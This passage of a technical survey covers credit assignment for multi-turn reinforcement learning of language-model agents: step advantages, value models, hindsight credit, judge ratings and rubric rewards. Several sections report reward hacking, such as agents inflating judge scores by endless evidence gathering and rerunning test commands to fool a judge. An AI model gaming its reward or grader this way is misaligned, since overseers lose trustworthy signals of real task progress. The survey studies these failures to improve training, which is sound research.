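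GiGPO discounts returns because one rollout can visit a state several times. Suppose an agent opens the wrong item from a results page, goes back, opens the right item and buys it, while another agent clicks through to the next page and fails. Opening the right item then has a return of 0.95, opening the wrong item 0.86, and clicking to the next page 0. The advantages are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. These rank the actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit, so GiGPO only partly avoids reinforcing mistakes that the agent later recovers from.

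GiGPO gets no extra learning signal from a state that appears only once in a group of rollouts. The mean return at that state is the rollout's own return R, so the step advantage is R − R = 0 and only the GRPO advantage remains. If no state repeats, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. GiGPO also gets no signal from a group in which every rollout fails, because all the returns are zero.

Early in training, more than a fifth of the state groups contained ten or more visits, because the agent repeated invalid actions and went in circles. GiGPO therefore has the most repeated visits to compare in small environments where an agent often gets stuck.

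GiGPO's matching may also be too loose. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it relies on the current observation and can therefore group turns with different histories. For example, two agents may be in the same kitchen when only one has already heated the food it needs. If that agent succeeds, GiGPO credits whatever it did in the kitchen. HGPO, a follow-up by Shuo He and co-authors, also considers the preceding turns when grouping states. In a comparison using the same software and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HGPO scored 1.6 points higher than GiGPO on household tasks and 4.9 points higher on shopping.

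### Matching states that are only similar

States visited once are common. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, counted them in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and found that they made up 30% to 36% of all steps. Their method, ProxMO, replaces the exact match with a weighted baseline:

$$A^{\text{step}}_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - \sum_j w_{ij}\,R_{j,t}, \qquad w_{ij} \propto e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)/0.1}$$

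The sum covers every rollout in the group, including rollout i. The similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects how many distinctive words the two state descriptions share.

Suppose a rollout succeeds, and the only other rollout in a similar state fails. If the similarity is 0.9, the successful rollout's own return gets 73% of the weight, so its step advantage is +0.27, where GiGPO would give zero. But the weights fall steeply as similarity drops. If all seven other rollouts fail and each has a similarity of 0.5, the advantage is less than 0.05. ProxMO therefore helps when states differ in a few words, but an unusual state still gets almost no step credit. The formula also compares only turns with the same number, so it misses a match between one rollout's fifth turn and another's eighth.

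ProxMO also scales the GRPO advantage up for successes on hard tasks and down for failures on easy ones. With the published settings, this scaling changes an advantage by at most 2.3%, so the similarity weights are the more likely source of ProxMO's gains. This is consistent with an ablation on ALFWorld, where removing the weights hurt performance more than removing the scaling.

### Learning a value for each turn

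A value model can credit a turn even if no other rollout reached a similar state. Turn-PPO, which Junbo Li and co-authors introduced in December 2025, treats a whole response as one action. The value model makes one prediction before each response, GAE runs from turn to turn, and PPO's clipping applies to the whole response. Credit then passes back through a few dozen turns at most instead of thousands of tokens, but every token in a response gets the same credit.

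Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate credit for turns and tokens together. One value model has two outputs, one predicting the return before each response and the other predicting it before each token. Each output trains on its own targets. VETTA then combines the two advantages for token j of turn k:

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}_j\,A^{\text{token}}_{k,j}\right)$$

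Suppose a turn has an advantage of +0.3 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The mean token advantage is 0.2, so with α = 1 the tokens receive 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which still average 0.3. The turn's advantage sets how much credit the response gets, and the token advantages only determine how that credit is distributed among the tokens.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 72.8% of tasks with the mean subtracted and 55.0% without. Such differences are hard to interpret because each figure comes from one training run, and in the same ablation, changes to the value model's training moved the scores about as much as changes to the credit rule did. With token credit alone, success rose from 44.8% to 67.4% when the value model also trained on turn targets that the policy never used. With turn credit alone, adding the unused token targets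 lowered success from 68.0% to 59.8%.

VETTA's value model keeps only the first two of the starting model's 28 layers. Compared with the full-depth version, this cut the time spent on the value model by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and the agents did better. The result fits GenAC's finding that ordinary value models gain little accuracy from being larger.

Assigning credit by turn delays the problem that made PPO collapse on long answers, but does not remove it. VETTA sets both the discount and λ to 0.95 for turns, so the final result loses about 10% of its weight with each turn back from the end. It keeps 36% of its weight ten turns from the end and 21% at fifteen turns, the length of the longest WebShop attempt. In a coding agent's rollout of roughly sixty turns, it would keep only 0.2% at the start, and credit for early turns would again depend almost entirely on the value model's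 predictions.

### Asking what success implies about a turn

Hindsight credit assignment compares how often the agent takes an action overall with how often it took that action in the rollouts that succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a \mid h, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid h)} = \frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}$$

where h is the history so far, and V and Q are the expected final scores before and after choosing action a. In the shop example, two of five rollouts ran a new search, so the action's overall frequency was 0.4, while its frequency among the successes was 1. The ratio is 2.5. Multiplying by the value of 0.4 gives an action value of 1 and an advantage of +0.6, exactly as in GiGPO. For going back, the ratio is zero and the advantage is −0.4.

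The identity is more useful when a model estimates the ratio, because counting requires other rollouts to reach the same state. HCAPO, which Hui-Ze Tan and co-authors introduced in March 2026, uses the policy itself as that model. According to *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026), HCAPO shows the policy the successful outcome and has it rescore each action it took. HCAPO then divides each score by the rollout's average score, caps the result and uses it to adjust the turn's credit.

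Dividing by the rollout's average instead of the action's ordinary probability can favor routine actions. An action that the policy would take 90% of the time anyway can outscore a decisive one whose probability rises from 10% to 30% given success. Zhang adds that knowing the outcome is not enough to tell luck from contribution.

Mukherjee and colleagues compare HCAPO with other methods on seven question-answering datasets, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that searches Wikipedia. The model answered 44.3% of the questions correctly when trained with HCAPO, 43.3% with GiGPO, and 37.4% with Search-R1, which learns from the final answer alone. The comparison doesn't include GRPO. It also doesn't report variation across repeated runs, so HCAPO's one-point lead over GiGPO means little.

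Their own method, TreeHCA, uses hindsight to decide where to gather more evidence. It works as follows:

1. The agent completes ten rollouts. After every turn, the policy reports how probable the correct answer is, given the transcript so far.
2. The software picks the six turns after which the correct answer became least probable compared with before, and returns to the point just before each one.
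3. At each point, the agent tries several alternative turns. The software picks one at random, favouring those that made the correct answer more probable, and the agent finishes the task from there. The original rollout stays in the data.
4. The second and third steps run once more, which makes 22 rollouts in all.
5. The final scores pass backwards through the resulting tree. Where paths branch, each branch counts in inverse proportion to its hindsight score.

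The inverse weights correct for the deliberate choice of promising alternatives. Suppose an original turn halved the probability of the correct answer and led to failure, and the alternative doubled it and led to success. Their hindsight scores are 0.5 and 2, so the normalized inverse weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If failure counts as −1 and success as +1, the turn before the fork gets −0.6, whereas a plain average would give zero. The correction is exact only for the alternative. The original turn is weighted too, although it came straight from the policy and needs no correction.

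TreeHCA has to rewind to earlier turns, which is possible here because the search tool is a fixed index that always returns the same results. Its ablation used one training run per version on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages. The full method, which uses hindsight to choose where to branch, scored 51.8%, compared with 51.2% for branching at uncertain turns and 49.0% for random branching. The full method's scores on this set had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across three training seeds, so the ablation cannot show that choosing branch points by hindsight works better than choosing them by uncertainty.

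### Measuring progress between tool calls

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, also use the probability of the correct answer, but as credit. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript after each tool call and reports the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. The gap d is the negative of that number plus 0.1, so it shrinks as the transcript makes the answer easier to predict. The credit for a tool call is

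$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap earns 0.69, one that changes nothing earns zero, and one that widens the gap loses credit. Because the credit depends on the ratio, raising the average token probability from 2% to 15% earns as much as raising it from 90% to nearly 100%. In single runs on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions over a fixed document collection, this formula scored 35.5%, compared with 32.4% for the plain change in log-probability and 30.0% for GRPO.

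A useful search often has no immediate effect, because the evidence appears only when the agent opens one of the results. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns. If a search earns no credit of its own and opening a page it found then halves the gap, the search receives 0.23 and the opening of the page 0.28. A useless turn just before a discovery gets the same benefit. Looking further ahead lowered the score, and the longest window tested scored 28.9%, below GRPO.

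Unlike the state-matching methods, TRACE changes the reward. The total credit depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent cannot raise it with empty tool calls, at least before the averaging. But the last gap differs between rollouts, and a failed rollout that found good evidence gets a positive total. The step rewards are therefore no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. This partial credit lets TRACE learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, where GRPO and GiGPO learn nothing. It also rewards anything that makes the answer more predictable, which could include a search query full of guesses. Tao and colleagues keep the final result as the main signal, and giving the turn credit too much weight reduced the score to 31.1%.

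### Mixing rollout credit and turn credit

GACA, the method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keeps GiGPO's two advantages and only changes how it mixes them. For each response, it divides the average surprise per token, meaning the negative log-probability, by the average over the rollout. With c as this ratio, the credit is

$$\lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1), \qquad A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda_t\,A^{\text{step}}_t$$

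A response of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the comparison with other turns at the same state, and a response at least twice as surprising gets all its credit from that comparison. The policy has already computed the probabilities, so the calculation takes 0.09 seconds in an iteration of about 372 seconds.

The ablations retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with the same settings each time:

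| How the credit mixes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Rollout credit only | 85.9 |
| Turn credit only | 84.6 |
| Best fixed mixture (half and half) | 93.1 |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the turns of each rollout | 88.5 |
| GACA | 96.9 |

Mixing the two signals in equal parts accounts for seven of the eleven points that GACA gains over rollout credit. The other four points amount to about five of the 128 test tasks, and each version had one training run. Surprise can reflect wording instead of an important choice, as with the opening word in the circle example. To check this, the researchers sampled 32 new responses at each of 64 states. Two responses from the same state led to different actions 18% of the time at the more surprising states and 10% at the others. Surprise therefore tracks real choice to some extent, but the test does not show that the choice affected the result.

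### How solid the gains are

The table compares each method with GRPO. The same researchers ran both the method and GRPO in every case except TreeHCA, whose GRPO scores come from another paper. "Repeats" gives the number of seeds where the results are averaged over several.

| Method | Policy size | Task | GRPO | With turn credit | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 1.5B | ALFWorld | 72.8 | 86.1 | 3 |
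| GiGPO | 1.5B | WebShop | 56.8 | 67.4 | 3 |
| GiGPO | 7B | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.2 | 3 |
| GiGPO | 7B | WebShop | 66.1 | 75.2 | 3 |
| ProxMO | 1.5B | ALFWorld | 70.3 | 90.6 | 3 |
| ProxMO | 1.5B | WebShop | 52.2 | 67.1 | 3 |
| ProxMO | 7B | ALFWorld | 79.8 | 94.5 | 3 |
| ProxMO | 7B | WebShop | 67.2 | 76.5 | 3 |
| Turn-PPO | 3B | Sokoban | 28.7 | 78.1 | 1 |
| VETTA | 3B | Sokoban | 28.7 | 84.9 | 1 |
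| Turn-PPO | 7B | ScienceWorld | 38.1 | 50.7 | 1 |
| VETTA | 7B | ScienceWorld | 38.1 | 52.2 | 1 |
| TreeHCA | 4B | Multi-step questions | 46.0 | 48.5 | 3 |
| TreeHCA | 8B | Multi-step questions | 48.0 | 50.3 | 3 |
| TRACE | 4B | BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0 | 35.6 | 1 |
| TRACE | 30B | BrowseComp-Plus | 36.4 | 42.6 | 1 |
| GACA | 1.5B | ALFWorld | 85.9 | 96.9 | 1 |

All the policies are Qwen models. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle that the agent sees as images, and the figures are for the version that gives a reward only on completion. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments. Chen and colleagues ran Turn-PPO themselves. They evaluated each trained Sokoban agent with three sampling seeds, which captures variation from sampling during evaluation but not variation between training runs.

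Most of the gain on Sokoban and ScienceWorld comes from crediting whole turns, since VETTA's token credit adds only 6.8 and 1.5 points to Turn-PPO's scores. With TRACE, the 30-billion-parameter agent also learned faster, scoring higher on BrowseComp-Plus after 160 training steps than the outcome-only version did after 200.

GRPO's score on a given benchmark varies a lot between papers. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GRPO, which uses rollout credit alone, scored 72.8% in Feng and colleagues' runs and 85.9% in GACA's, which trained for 300 updates and kept the best checkpoint. The higher figure is about equal to GiGPO's published score, but GiGPO reached 93.3% when another team ran it with a newer version of the training software and a four-turn history. A lead over a score quoted from another paper can therefore reflect the set-up more than the method. This may be true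 of VETTA's reported leads over GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop, which are measured against quoted scores.

GiGPO also does worse than GRPO on some tasks. In Tao and colleagues' tests on BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 27.7% against GRPO's 30.0% with the smaller model and 33.0% against 36.4% with the larger one. On Sokoban with extra rewards along the way, it scored 47.7% against GRPO's 60.9%. States rarely repeat exactly in open-ended research, which would explain why GiGPO didn't help there, but not why it scored lower than GRPO.

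None of these papers trains an agent to repair software or operate a desktop computer. The household tasks allow up to 50 turns, the shopping tasks 15 and TRACE's searches 60. Coding agents often take more turns than that, and Zhang puts desktop work at up to a million tokens. TRACE's agent has 30 billion parameters, but no other policy has more than 8 billion. Pu and colleagues found that larger groups of rollouts were enough on AppWorld without any turn credit. GiGPO, ProxMO, GACA and TRACE all used groups of eight, so it is unclear how much of their gain would remain with larger groups.

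TRACE and TreeHCA also need a short reference answer whose probability a model can measure. A working code change has no single correct wording, and a research report has no reference answer. To credit individual turns in such tasks, a developer has to match states, train a value model or ask a judge.

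## Adding a judge's score for each turn

A judge is a language model that reads each of the agent's turns along with the tool's reply and rates how useful the turn was. Training then adds the rating to the credit from the final result. This method doesn't need repeated states or a short reference answer, and it can distinguish good turns from bad ones even when every rollout in a group fails. But because the agent is rewarded for high ratings, it can learn to collect them instead of finishing its task.

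### From ratings to credit

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a model to edit film trailers. Their procedure is typical:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times, and a grader scores each finished result.
2. A judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, reads each rollout ten turns at a time, including the tools' replies and some of the images. It does not see the agent's separate reasoning text.
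3. The judge gives a turn +1 for new information or real progress, 0 for routine work, and −1 for a demonstrated error or pointless repetition. It abstains if the evidence is missing. It rates every turn three times, and the software averages the valid ratings.
4. The software compares each turn's average with the averages for the same turn number in the other rollouts, and adds the result to the outcome advantage.

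In symbols, with r_{i,t} the average rating of turn t in rollout i:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}_t(r)}{\mathrm{std}_t(r)}$$

The weight λ, which is unrelated to the λ in GAE, sets how much the judge's score counts. Every token in a turn gets the same credit. Comparing rollouts at the same turn gives only a rough comparison, because by turn 20 one may be nearly finished while another has barely started.

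Subtracting the mean is important, because training on raw ratings that are mostly positive makes nearly every turn more likely. FALCA's shaped advantages can have the same effect. When *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) replaced GRPO's advantage with raw turn ratings from a language model, the score on multi-turn tasks fell from 35.6 to 33.0. The exact way of centring the scores may matter less, since *ExpRL* (2026) found similar results with three ways of turning a judge's scores into advantages.

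### Judges that see the answer

During training, a judge can use information that the agent never gets, such as the correct solution. This helps most with turns that gather information. Suppose an agent asks a user how a function should treat an empty list. A judge with access to the finished code can check whether the function has a special case for empty lists, and so whether the question was worth asking.

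Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, tested this on a programming task in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has up to ten exchanges with a simulated user and then submits a function. The function must pass ten hidden tests. Their judge, which they call a critic, starts as a language model and learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task. Its training raises the total of its turn scores for the conversation with the better result. A turn's score is

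$$A(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}$$

where o_t is the conversation so far, a_t the response of L tokens, and c the reference solution. π_θ is the critic and π_ref its frozen starting copy. Except for c and the averaging over tokens, this is the log-ratio that Yuan, Li and colleagues used to get step scores from outcome labels.

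The critic's scores then replace the outcome signal. At each recorded turn, the policy generates 16 responses, the critic ranks them, and the policy is trained to prefer a response from the top half over one from the bottom half. This training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

| Training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4 |
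| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL, scores not averaged over tokens | 3.6 |

Without the reference solution, the critic was worse than no critic. In the last row, the policy learned to write shorter and shorter responses. Zhou and colleagues also used a Llama model as the judge, without training it, to pick the best of several responses at each turn. This helped only a little, even when the judge had the reference solution, because the length and format of a response easily swayed its choices.

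All the methods learned from the same recorded conversations, but SWEET-RL also needed the extra candidate responses. With only 3,000 training samples, it did worse than DPO on whole conversations because the critic had too little to learn from. Because the experiment used only recorded data, it doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against a critic for a long time and can find the critic's mistakes.

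*Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a list of the evidence each question requires instead of the full solution. A stronger model compiles the list from the agent's own early rollouts. For every tool call, the judge decides whether the call was looking for something on the list and whether the agent's next reasoning picked up the information. Only the first call for an item raises the score, and repeated or irrelevant calls lower it. The judge's verdicts add up to a single reward for the rollout, so every turn still gets the same credit.

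### A judge on long and short tasks

Zhao and colleagues' study is the most useful on this question because it compares several signals on the same tasks, some much longer than others. They divided the released trailers of 49 films into short stretches and built four types of task from them:

- *Content Selection*: pick the right shots from a pool of candidates.
- *Narrative Sequencing*: put the chosen shots in order.
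- *Rough Cut*: set where each shot starts and ends.
- *Fine Cut*: add dialogue, music and transitions, and render the video.

The training set has 716 tasks from 43 films, and the validation set has 81 tasks from the other six. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained for 50 updates, each with eight rollouts of 16 tasks. One run used only the outcome score, which came from a checker, a grading model or both, depending on the task. Another added the judge's score at a fixed weight of 0.5. A third lowered that weight to zero partway through. Two more runs used self-distillation instead of rewards. The table gives average scores over four attempts at each validation task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

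| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Judge, fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Judge, decayed weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 |
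| Self-distillation, turn suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

Outcome reward alone worked well on the three shorter types, where the trained agent took 32 to 38 turns on average. It helped much less on Fine Cut, where the agent averaged 65. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because Fine Cut rollouts mix good and bad turns more evenly, and uniform credit cannot separate them. On their scale, 0 means the rated turns are all good or all bad, and 1 means an even split. Fine Cut scored 0.65, and the other types scored 0.30 to 0.39. The judge itself rated the turns, so these scores would be misleading if its ratings of Fine Cut turns were inaccurate.

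### What went wrong at a fixed weight

With a fixed weight, the judge's scores kept rising throughout training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent's behaviour on the validation tasks shows why:

| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Images viewed | Rollouts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Judge, fixed weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
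| Judge, decayed weight | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

The agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns before submitting anything. Its Content Selection score was 0.482, about the same as the 0.478 an agent would get by submitting every candidate shot. Training did the most harm on tasks that had been short. Content Selection went from 22 turns before training to 70, and Narrative Sequencing from 15 to 85, close to the limit of 100. Fine Cut already took 87 turns before training and had little room to get longer, which may be why its score still improved.

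Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the overuse of habits that were helpful at first, such as inspecting the footage. The judge's scoring rules could cause this overuse. Suppose that at turn 20, six of eight rollouts inspect more footage and get +1, while two announce that they are finished, which counts as a status update and gets 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.46. After weighting, each inspecting turn gets +0.27 and each finishing turn −0.81. Finishing therefore becomes less likely unless the rollout's outcome advantage is above 0.81. The rule against repetition does little to prevent this, because it applies only when the agent runs the identical command three turns in a row and gets matching output.

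### Why lowering the weight helped

In the third run, the weight stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then fell along a steep curve, reaching 0.06 at update 25 and zero at update 30. The last 20 updates used only the outcome reward. The judge could therefore influence the agent's habits at update 30, but not its training objective after that.

The agent kept much of the useful behaviour. It viewed 130 images per rollout, compared with 84 for the outcome-only agent, and reasoned at greater length. It also went back to finishing its work, though limits still cut off 6.2% of its rollouts. On the shorter tasks it did about as well as the outcome-only agent, and on Fine Cut it did 45% better.

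The study has several limits:

- Each method had only one training run.
- The researchers chose the decay window after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. The decayed run also continues from that run's checkpoint at update 20, so it isn't an independent test of the schedule.
- Fifty updates of 16 tasks cover the training set about once. Outcome-only training might catch up on Fine Cut if it continued, or the decayed agent might lose its lead.
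- Nearly nine tenths of the overall gain comes from the 26 Fine Cut tasks, and a grading model supplies the whole score on those.
- The three reward-based runs used equal numbers of rollouts, but not equal compute. The decayed agent made almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent, and the judge needed about 24 calls to rate an 80-turn rollout.

A test of one 9-billion-parameter model on one kind of work also cannot show how long a task must be for a judge to be worthwhile. Pu and colleagues' larger groups are another possible remedy for Fine Cut that nobody has tried.

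### Self-distillation on the same tasks

Self-distillation gives denser supervision than a judge because it trains the agent at every token toward a copy of itself that has extra information. Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher. In one run, the teacher received the reference answer. In the other, Gemini 3.8 Flash suggested a next action before each turn, and only the teacher received the suggestion.

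With reference answers, the agent barely changed. The copy usually agreed with the agent. The 5% of turns where they disagreed most accounted for 47% of the total disagreement but only 18% of the tokens, so averaging over all tokens may have diluted the useful part of the signal.

With suggestions, the disagreement was about 15 times larger and the agent's behavior deteriorated badly. Its reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, its rollouts shrank from 42 turns to 12, and in 35% of them it never looked at an image. Zhao and colleagues do not establish the cause, but a likely one is that a model already told what to do has little reason to think or look, so the agent learned to skip both without ever getting the suggestions itself.

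The comparison is unfair to self-distillation, which had one rollout per task while the other methods had eight. More data might have helped the version with reference answers, but it would hardly have been enough to make the other version work.

### Two positive results

A judge can also misread turns. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found that step scorers built for mathematics made two kinds of mistake when scoring agents that analyse data. They missed silent errors, where code runs normally but gives a wrong result. They also gave very low scores to harmless exploratory errors, such as guessing a column name wrongly and correcting it after seeing the error message.

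Their own judge, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and can run code to check the agent's work. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error the agent can correct, and 0 for an error it cannot. To train a 7-billion-parameter policy, they averaged the step scores over the rollout and weighted that average equally with the outcome reward. If the judge's score for the last step disagreed with the outcome, the outcome replaced that score.

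The policy trained with the judge answered 78.7% of questions correctly on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two data-analysis benchmarks. It beat a policy trained on outcomes alone, whose scores the paper shows only in a chart. In the outcome-only run, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps, and reward stopped rising. With the judge, entropy stayed near 0.18 and reward kept rising, though the judge's scores make up half of that reward.

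Qiu and colleagues list one set of training settings, with groups of four, so the two runs appear to have used the same number of rollouts. But only one run used a judge, which took about 21,000 tokens per check. The method averages the step scores, so the result is not evidence that turn-level credit helps. The judge may have helped mainly by making scores differ within small groups and by keeping the policy varied. CANOPY's larger groups and KL penalty address the same problems without a judge.

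In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each turn separate credit. A judge reads each action and the environment's reply, then rates the action. Training adds this rating to the final score before comparing actions with the same turn number. On AIME 2024, a 4-billion-parameter model that calls tools to solve mathematics problems reached an accuracy of 0.25, compared with 0.19 for outcome reward only, a gain of about two problems. An 8-billion-parameter model operating a desktop computer scored 0.33 with the judge and 0.31 without it, measured on the training tasks. Both comparisons used eight rollouts per task and the same number of training steps, but the judge required additional compute.

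The same paper had more success with self-distillation than Zhao and colleagues did. In simulations of users with particular preferences, the judge wrote a hint only when the user's reply contained a real correction. The software chose whichever of three hints changed the model's token probabilities least, and it capped the size of each token's update. Combining self-distillation with the judge's ratings taught the model the users' preferences in 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for ratings alone and 29.7 for distillation alone.

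### Choices in setting up a judge

**Which turns to score.** Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, checked which kinds of turn were associated with success and revised their rewards accordingly. Their scores come from rules, but the same check applies to a judge's scores. In 5,952 rollouts of a customer-service task, looking up a record was about equally common in successes and failures, so they cut the reward for each lookup from 0.3 to zero. Calling a tool exactly as the reference solution does was strongly associated with success and kept its full reward.

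With a 30-billion-parameter model, the first design scored 54.0%, compared with 68.0% for training on the outcome reward alone, although Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of that gap to a lower learning rate. The corrected design reached 69.5%, only three more successes in 200 test conversations than the outcome-only run, so the check mainly prevented harm. The check measures only association, so a lookup that every rollout makes will show no association with success, even if no rollout could succeed without it.

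**How to combine the scores.** OpenClaw-RL adds the judge's rating to the outcome. If the outcome is 0 or 1 and the rating is −1, 0 or +1, a well-rated turn in a failed rollout gets 1 and a badly rated turn in a successful rollout gets 0, so the rating outweighs the outcome. Zhao and colleagues normalize the two scores separately and weight the judge's score, which makes its influence easier to control. But even at a weight of 0.5, the judge's score could outweigh moderate differences in outcome.

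Another option is to use the judge's scores only to take credit away. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific agent model, describes weights that reduce or reverse a turn's credit for mistakes such as invalid tool names and repeated calls. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) keeps a judge that can give positive rewards, but adds rule-based scores of −1 or 0 for each tool call. These catch agents that rerun the same test command to make the judge believe they are fixing something. *RLVP* (2026) also argues for penalties that a program can check and warns that agents can game a learned judge. If turns can only lose credit, an agent cannot raise its total by adding turns, though it may learn to do as little as possible.

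**When to remove the judge's reward.** The video-editing study supports removing the judge's reward once it has taught the agent useful habits, but a fixed point such as update 20 will not suit every task. A safer rule is to track the outcome score and the share of rollouts that finish, and to start lowering the weight when either stalls or falls while the judge's scores are still rising. In the fixed-weight run, the outcome reward began to fall only after update 30, so waiting for the fall would have meant acting at least ten updates later than Zhao and colleagues did. Nobody has compared the two schedules.

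Some developers keep the judge's reward throughout training and report only the final gain. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), on a 3-billion-parameter agent model, reports that action errors fell by 20% and the task score rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0 during training with turn-level scores in the reward. It reports no comparison run with outcome rewards alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the judge.

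**Keeping the judge separate from the outcome grader**

If one model scores both the turns and the outcome, its blind spots affect both scores, and you can no longer tell from the outcome score that the agent is exploiting them. Zhao and colleagues scored turns with Gemini 3.8 Flash and results with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is how they could see the fall in outcome scores. The separation is only partial, because two models from one company may share preferences. Where the task allows it, a test suite or a program that compares the result with a known answer is a better check. Fine Cut, like most open-ended work, has no such check, so the grader's scoring has to be reliable.

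## Grading by rubric instead of right or wrong

Like the Fine Cut trailers, medical advice, research reports and written proofs usually have no automatic check. Developers often grade such work with a rubric written for each task. A judge checks the finished answer against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one score. Developers also use rubrics to rank wrong answers on tasks that do have a known answer.

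### From criteria to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the formula that later papers use as their starting point:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward is the same formula with a single criterion.

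One question gives a patient's blood results and asks how much sodium bicarbonate a doctor should give in the first four hours. The rubric puts a weight of 5 on applying the right formula, 5 on recommending a safe dose, 4 on explaining why the first dose should be only a partial correction, and 2 or 3 on details such as showing the arithmetic. It also includes a "pitfall", a mistake that an answer earns weight in training for avoiding.

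Suppose the rubric for a physics problem has four criteria: the correct answer (weight 5), a justified method (2), a check of the result (2) and a statement of the units (1). A wrong answer that meets the other three criteria scores 5/10, or 0.5, the same as a correct answer that meets none of them. Correct answers are certain to outscore wrong ones only if the weight on correctness exceeds the sum of the other weights, and here both are 5.

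### Ranking a group of wrong answers

Under a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers. With the rubric, the same group might look like this:

| Criteria met | Number of answers | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, check and units | 1 | 0.5 | +1.66 |
| Method and check | 1 | 0.4 | +1.11 |
| Method and units | 1 | 0.3 | +0.55 |
| Method only | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
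| None | 3 | 0 | −1.11 |

Training now favours answers that justify their method and check their result, which may eventually lead to correct answers. But the top answer, though wrong, gets an advantage of +1.66, more than the +1.29 each correct answer got in the earlier group, where three of eight succeeded. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences among failures until they count as much as the difference between failure and success.

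The rubric does not show which step earned the grade, so every token of the top answer gets +1.66, including the tokens where the answer went wrong.

### Keeping correct answers ahead

Two common changes to the formula keep correct answers ahead of polished wrong ones. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, which trains models to answer questions about images, blend the rubric score with a right-or-wrong score for the final answer:

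$$R = \alpha\,R_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a gate, which gives a score of zero to any answer that fails a criterion marked as essential. The table applies both changes to the physics rubric, with α at 0.5 and correctness as the only essential criterion.

| Answer | Right or wrong | Rubric sum | Blend | Gate |
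|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no small criteria | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, all small criteria | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong, method only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

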